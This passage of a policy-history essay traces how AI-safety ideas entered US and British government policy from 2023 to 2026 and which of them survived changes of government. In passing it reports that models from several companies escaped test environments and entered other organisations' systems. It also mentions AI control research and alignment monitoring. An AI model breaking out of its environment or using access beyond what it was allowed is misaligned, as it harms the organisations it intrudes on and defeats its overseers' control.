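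If advocates choose words that officials already like, an official's use of those words is weaker evidence that the advocates persuaded them. Terms that officials disliked may have disappeared before reaching a government document. Advocates can also change the content of their proposals to appeal to officials. Alstott assured senators that oversight would "bolster U.S. competitiveness" and compared safety reviews with the government's existing reviews of rocket launches. He may have believed both points, but they also suited his audience.

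Officials and funders also select experts. Open Philanthropy wrote in *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2024), a record of a further $2.5 million gift, that it had been impressed with Matheny's earlier work on technology and security, so it was backing someone whose views it already knew. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that companies do the same, supporting people who sincerely agree with them "rather than paying them to change their view".

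Such funding can change policy even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose five of 20 experts favour a reporting rule, and a funder pays for those five to work in Washington. If officials consult those five and one opponent of the rule, they hear 83% support for a proposal that only 25% of the experts favour. All six gave honest opinions, so an investigator who looked only for dishonest ones would miss the funder's influence.

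Research is also hard to separate from advocacy when the same people do both. Within about 18 months, Alstott, a researcher and former official, wrote a private licensing proposal and testified before Congress. His testimony includes a note that it "is not a research publication", although RAND witnesses routinely draw on the organisation's research. Classifying the documents works better than classifying the people. The same person may write a paper estimating how much compute models use, which is research, and a memo to Congress requesting a threshold, which is advocacy.

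### Without the advocates

RAND's advocacy mattered only if something would have been different without it. For example, the government might have adopted the same idea later, worded it differently, or never adopted it.

Later events make "never" unlikely for the general idea that the government should examine the most capable models. Trump had revoked Biden's order, yet in early June 2026, less than two weeks after Kahn reported on the lobbying, he signed Executive Order 14409, which created a category of "covered frontier models". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the new order's tasks resemble those in Biden's.

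The new order uses a different test. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* explains that agencies will use a classified benchmark to measure a model's ability at tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency will decide whether the model qualifies. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule* points out that the Treasury leads a new clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity, which reflects concern about banks. None of this requires compute thresholds or DNA screening, so a government worried about cyberattacks could have reached a similar policy without RAND's proposals.

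The comparison is imperfect because officials in 2026 had Biden's order to copy or react against, the word "frontier" was already common in Washington, and models had become far more capable. The 2023 advocates may still have had some influence on the new order, even though the officials who wrote it rejected the old one.

The specific rules of 2023 probably depended more on advocates. Someone had to suggest reporting computing clusters and choose a threshold number of operations, and few people in government had the expertise. Without RAND, another adviser could have supplied a compute threshold, since Altman and *Frontier AI Regulation* had already proposed using one. The White House might still have issued an order before the British summit, based on the companies' July commitments and existing worries about weapons. But that order would have been less likely to combine reports on training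 runs, reports on computing clusters and screening of synthetic DNA, all of which Alstott had put together on a single page six weeks before the actual order.

Such questions may be harder to answer about the 2026 policy. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit against the government, alleges that the White House announced in August that it had finished a framework for reviewing models before release, but refused to disclose its contents. Investigators would first need access to the framework to compare it with an advocate's proposal, as the table above does for Biden's order.

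## Do the concepts outlast the officials who adopted them?

The White House officials who worked on Biden's order left their posts by January 2025, and the British ministers who organised the Bletchley summit had lost theirs six months earlier. These departures offer a rough test, since a concept that was in policy only because particular officials believed in it should fade when they go. If successors with no loyalty to them keep it, it must have had some other support.

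Elections are a better test than dismissals of whether concepts outlast the officials who adopted them. A president who fires an adviser may be rejecting the adviser's ideas, in which case the same decision explains both the departure and what happens to the ideas. British voters in July 2024 and American voters that November were mostly deciding on other issues, and the officials in charge of AI policy changed as a result.

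A concept's survival or disappearance after a change of government is easy to misread. A concept can persist only because nobody has repealed it. It can disappear and then return because of an event that would have alarmed any government. A new government may also drop a policy just because its opponents wrote it. And advocates can start again with the new officials after an election, so a concept that survives didn't depend on its first sponsors but may still have depended on advocacy. The most informative cases are those in which successors removed a policy they disliked and later put part of it into a policy of their own.

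### What Trump's officials kept in 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service. Some papers wrongly credit Executive Order 14179, which he signed three days later. The mistake is easy to make because Trump himself wrote in a December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), that he had revoked his predecessor's policy "pursuant to" 14179. In 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump told agencies to review what they had done under Biden's order and asked for an action plan.

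Biden's order on AI was one of 78 orders and memoranda that Order 14148 cancelled at once, but its inclusion was probably deliberate. Republicans had promised in their 2024 platform to repeal it because they thought it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Those complaints don't show what they thought about testing whether models could help with weapons.

The federal compute threshold lasted sixteen weeks longer than the order. In the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department had restricted exports of the unpublished weights (the trained parameters) of models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. The new administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. Anyone who saw the threshold in a federal regulation in April might have thought the new officials supported it, but they hadn't gotten to it yet.

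The AI Safety Institute lasted longer, under another name. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, he said that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Yet he left the centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and told it to keep making voluntary agreements with developers and testing models for national security risks. Under Biden, such agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had given NIST access to major new models before and after release. Lutnick also gave the centre a very different task, resisting "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

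The AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. It identified nearly a hundred federal actions, according to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025), most of them meant to speed up innovation, build infrastructure or win export markets. But the plan's drafters also recommended:

- testing frontier models for cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks, with the renamed centre in the lead;
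- funding research on interpretability (how a model works inside), on robustness against attack, and on "AI control";
- making institutions that receive federal research money buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and customers.

The DNA rule is close to the one in Biden's order. By then, AI safety researchers were using "control" specifically to mean keeping a model from doing harm even if it is trying to. Someone had to put these passages in after Trump had cancelled the original policy, so inertia can't explain them.

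Other parts of Biden's approach did not come back. The drafters wanted NIST to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. The concerns that survived the change of government were mostly those that a security agency would recognise. This pattern fits an explanation based on national security at least as well as one based on AI safety research.

The plan's main staff drafter, Dean Ball, had been a prominent critic of California's SB 1047. He and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for warning about loss of control, had also co-written a 2024 proposal for more transparency at frontier AI companies. Ball had no obligation to Biden's officials, but he knew the ideas well. So although the election had removed one group of people familiar with the research, it had also brought in at least one other person who was.

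### Testing returns in 2026

Government testing became a White House dispute in May 2026, when technology executives lobbied Trump against an order asking developers for early access to their strongest models. Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days' access, and the version he signed on 2 June asked for up to 30. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) described the signed version as friendlier to business. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, noted that the final text was nearly identical to a draft Politico had published on 22 May, although changing even one number can matter a good deal.

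Trump opened his order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) by praising his administration for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that Biden had placed on developers. He then told officials to find "the threshold at which an AI model should be designated a 'covered frontier model'". Both "frontier" and "threshold" were familiar from 2023, but this threshold is a score on the classified cyber benchmark, not an amount of compute. A "covered frontier model" is thus a frontier model that could be dangerous, which is closer to GovAI's July 2023 definition than Biden's interim threshold was. The drafters may not have had GovAI in mind, though, because security agencies would worry about hacking anyway.

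The concept behind Biden's term "dual-use foundation model" survived after the term itself disappeared. The Congressional Research Service compares the new category to the dual-use goods, such as lasers and sensors, that many governments control under the Wassenaar Arrangement. It also reports that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Biden's reporting rules had not given officials that kind of power.

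In July 2026 the research service still saw a shift from "AI safety", such as aligning models with human values, to "AI security", such as protecting systems from attack. But there were already signs of the older concern with safety. Three days after signing the June order, Trump had instructed national security agencies to make sure any AI they adopted was "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

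### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

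- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board, to which the others report.

The controls must cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, the same three examples, in the same order, that Lutnick had given the renamed institute. That list seems to reuse the administration's existing vocabulary. The new elements are alignment and a promise to ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.

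The obvious reason for the additions is that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all recently disclosed that models had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, called the accord Washington's response to "the most alarming run" of AI safety failures yet. The administration had shown little interest in misaligned models but took up the subject within weeks of those disclosures, so the incidents explain the timing better than advocacy does. They don't explain why officials chose the word "alignment", but researchers had already given the problem that name, and by 2026 the companies involved used it daily.

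The outside auditor is more surprising, because Alstott had recommended independent assessment in 2023 and Biden's order had left it out. The idea may have come from research, since Jonas Schuett of GovAI had proposed in 2022 that AI companies adopt a standard corporate model with several lines of defence against risk. It may also have come from finance. Listed American companies have long had internal controls, outside auditors and independent audit committees, and Jay Clayton, who chairs the government's AI task force, used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission. A drafter could have copied the whole structure from those companies without ever reading a paper on AI safety.

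The accord has much less force than Biden's order because it creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. At the same event, the vice president defended working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The accord does mention that laws or regulations might eventually make sense. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

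The accord gave no dates, but the companies and the task force set some on 3 December. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
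| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee |

A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, because the auditor has no deadline for finishing the work. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, also ties "alignment" closely to the summer's incidents. Companies are to monitor it "around critical areas" so that models do not access systems "in unexpected ways". Researchers use the term more broadly, since a model can pursue the wrong goal without breaking into anything.

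### "Super Intelligence" without superintelligence

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). It requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", instead of "artificial intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and other documents that are not statutes.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the one-word form famous with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defined a superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A chess program did not qualify, however well it played, because it was good only at chess. Bostrom worried that a superintelligence with badly chosen goals might be impossible to stop.

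Trump's definition sets no such standard. The passage quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, which is a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. That definition includes chess programs and spam filters, so the term has entered official policy without the concept.

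The reasons given for the change retain some of the older meaning. The order praises "today's frontier systems" for doing much more than imitating parts of human intelligence, although its definition also covers far simpler systems. On 4 December Trump said that the technology "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that". But the stated purpose of the new name was to convey promise and potential, and Trump has similarly renamed other things, including the Gulf of Mexico. He also said that people were already using the name. Meta had named a division Superintelligence Labs in 2025, so he may have picked up the word from companies' publicity without encountering Bostrom's argument.

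The change does not directly alter anyone's obligations. Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), an alert from an American law firm, explains that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording, and warns of confusion if federal language diverges from state laws and international standards. Even the accord signed that day, which has "Super Intelligence" in its title, applies its four layers to "frontier models". The older term is still needed to specify which models matter, because "Super Intelligence" refers to all AI.

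This could change. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a legal definition. If Congress enacted a definition that covered only systems more capable than people, the official term would match the concept.

For now, officials in Washington use "super intelligence" in two senses. Representative Ted Lieu promised that Congress would reserve the term for frontier language models that had reached, or nearly reached, that level. Under the broader federal definition, the ban on superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders wants would cover weather forecasting. Governor Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence". Federal agencies have mostly adopted "super intelligence", though unevenly. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance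 "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects it listed have "AI" in their names.

Word counts of American documents now show a steep rise in "super intelligence" from October 2026 and a fall in "AI". Neither change is evidence of how worried the government is.

### Britain after Sunak

The Labour Party won the British election of July 2024, and Keir Starmer replaced Rishi Sunak as prime minister. Labour's manifesto had promised to go further than Sunak on frontier AI, with binding rules for the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that month, which set out the new government's plans for legislation, included a softer version of this promise. A year later the government had still not introduced a bill.

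Peter Kyle, Starmer's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, three days after Britain refused to sign the Paris statement and four months before Lutnick removed "safety" from the American institute's name. Kyle said the institute's work would not change, which was largely true of its tests for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. But the government also said the institute would not focus on bias, which had been part of its remit in 2023, or on freedom of speech. The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office, to study problems such as fraud and AI-generated images of child abuse.

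The institute remained concerned with misaligned models, though the word "Security" in its name might suggest that it had turned to hackers and criminals instead. In July 2025 it increased Britain's spending on alignment by launching a £15 million research fund, with partners that included Anthropic and Amazon.

Britain is nevertheless a poor test of whether the concepts could outlast their sponsors, because most of the sponsors stayed. Ian Hogarth remained chair of the institute. Matt Clifford, who had represented Sunak in preparing the summit, wrote the Labour government's AI plan of January 2025 and recommended that ministers continue to support the institute and expand it. Jade Leung, a main contributor to *Frontier AI Regulation*, became Starmer's AI adviser in 2025 while still the institute's chief technology officer. The Keynesian economists in Weir's study had also stayed after the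 ministers who brought them in left.

### What survived, and what that rules out

The table separates the concept from the word and from any rule that depended on it. The American entries are about the federal government.

| Concept | United States | Britain | Explanation the row weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI | Concept and word survive; the reporting duty has gone | Concept and word survive; there was never a binding rule | In the US, that the concept lasted only as long as its carriers |
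| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Concept survives, mostly under the name "national security risks"; testing is voluntary | Concept survives; testing is voluntary | In the US, inertia, because Trump's officials had to recommend the tests again |
| Loss of control | Concept faded from the institute's brief in 2025 and partly returned in 2026 as "alignment"; voluntary pledges only | Concept and word survive; no binding rule | In the US, that advocacy alone sets the timing |
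| Compute threshold | Concept, word and rule have all gone, though state laws kept 10²⁶ | Never a rule | That researchers had persuaded federal officials for good |
| Screening of synthetic DNA | Concept and word survive; the Action Plan recommended a funding condition | Labour issued voluntary guidance in October 2024 | Strategic use, as DNA suppliers win few headlines |
| Bias and discrimination by AI | Trump's officials rejected the concept | The institute dropped the work; equality law still applies | Inertia, which should have preserved this too |
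| Superintelligence | Word only, for all AI | Not adopted | That officials who use advocates' words have accepted their argument |

The American rows are stronger evidence than the British ones. Trump's officials had criticised the old policy and replaced most of the people behind it, so they needed a reason to keep any of it. National security would have been reason enough to keep the tests and the DNA screening. It less easily explains why they kept the concept of loss of control, because before the incidents of 2026 few people outside AI research treated a model's own behaviour as a threat.

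No row in the table is strong evidence against the explanation based on company interests. The federal duty that bound AI developers disappeared, and its replacements are mostly voluntary: early access, the accord's controls, and auditors whom the companies choose. Even DNA screening burdens other industries. The suspension of Anthropic's model is the clearest exception, and it concerned cyberattacks, which governments feared long before anyone wrote about frontier AI.
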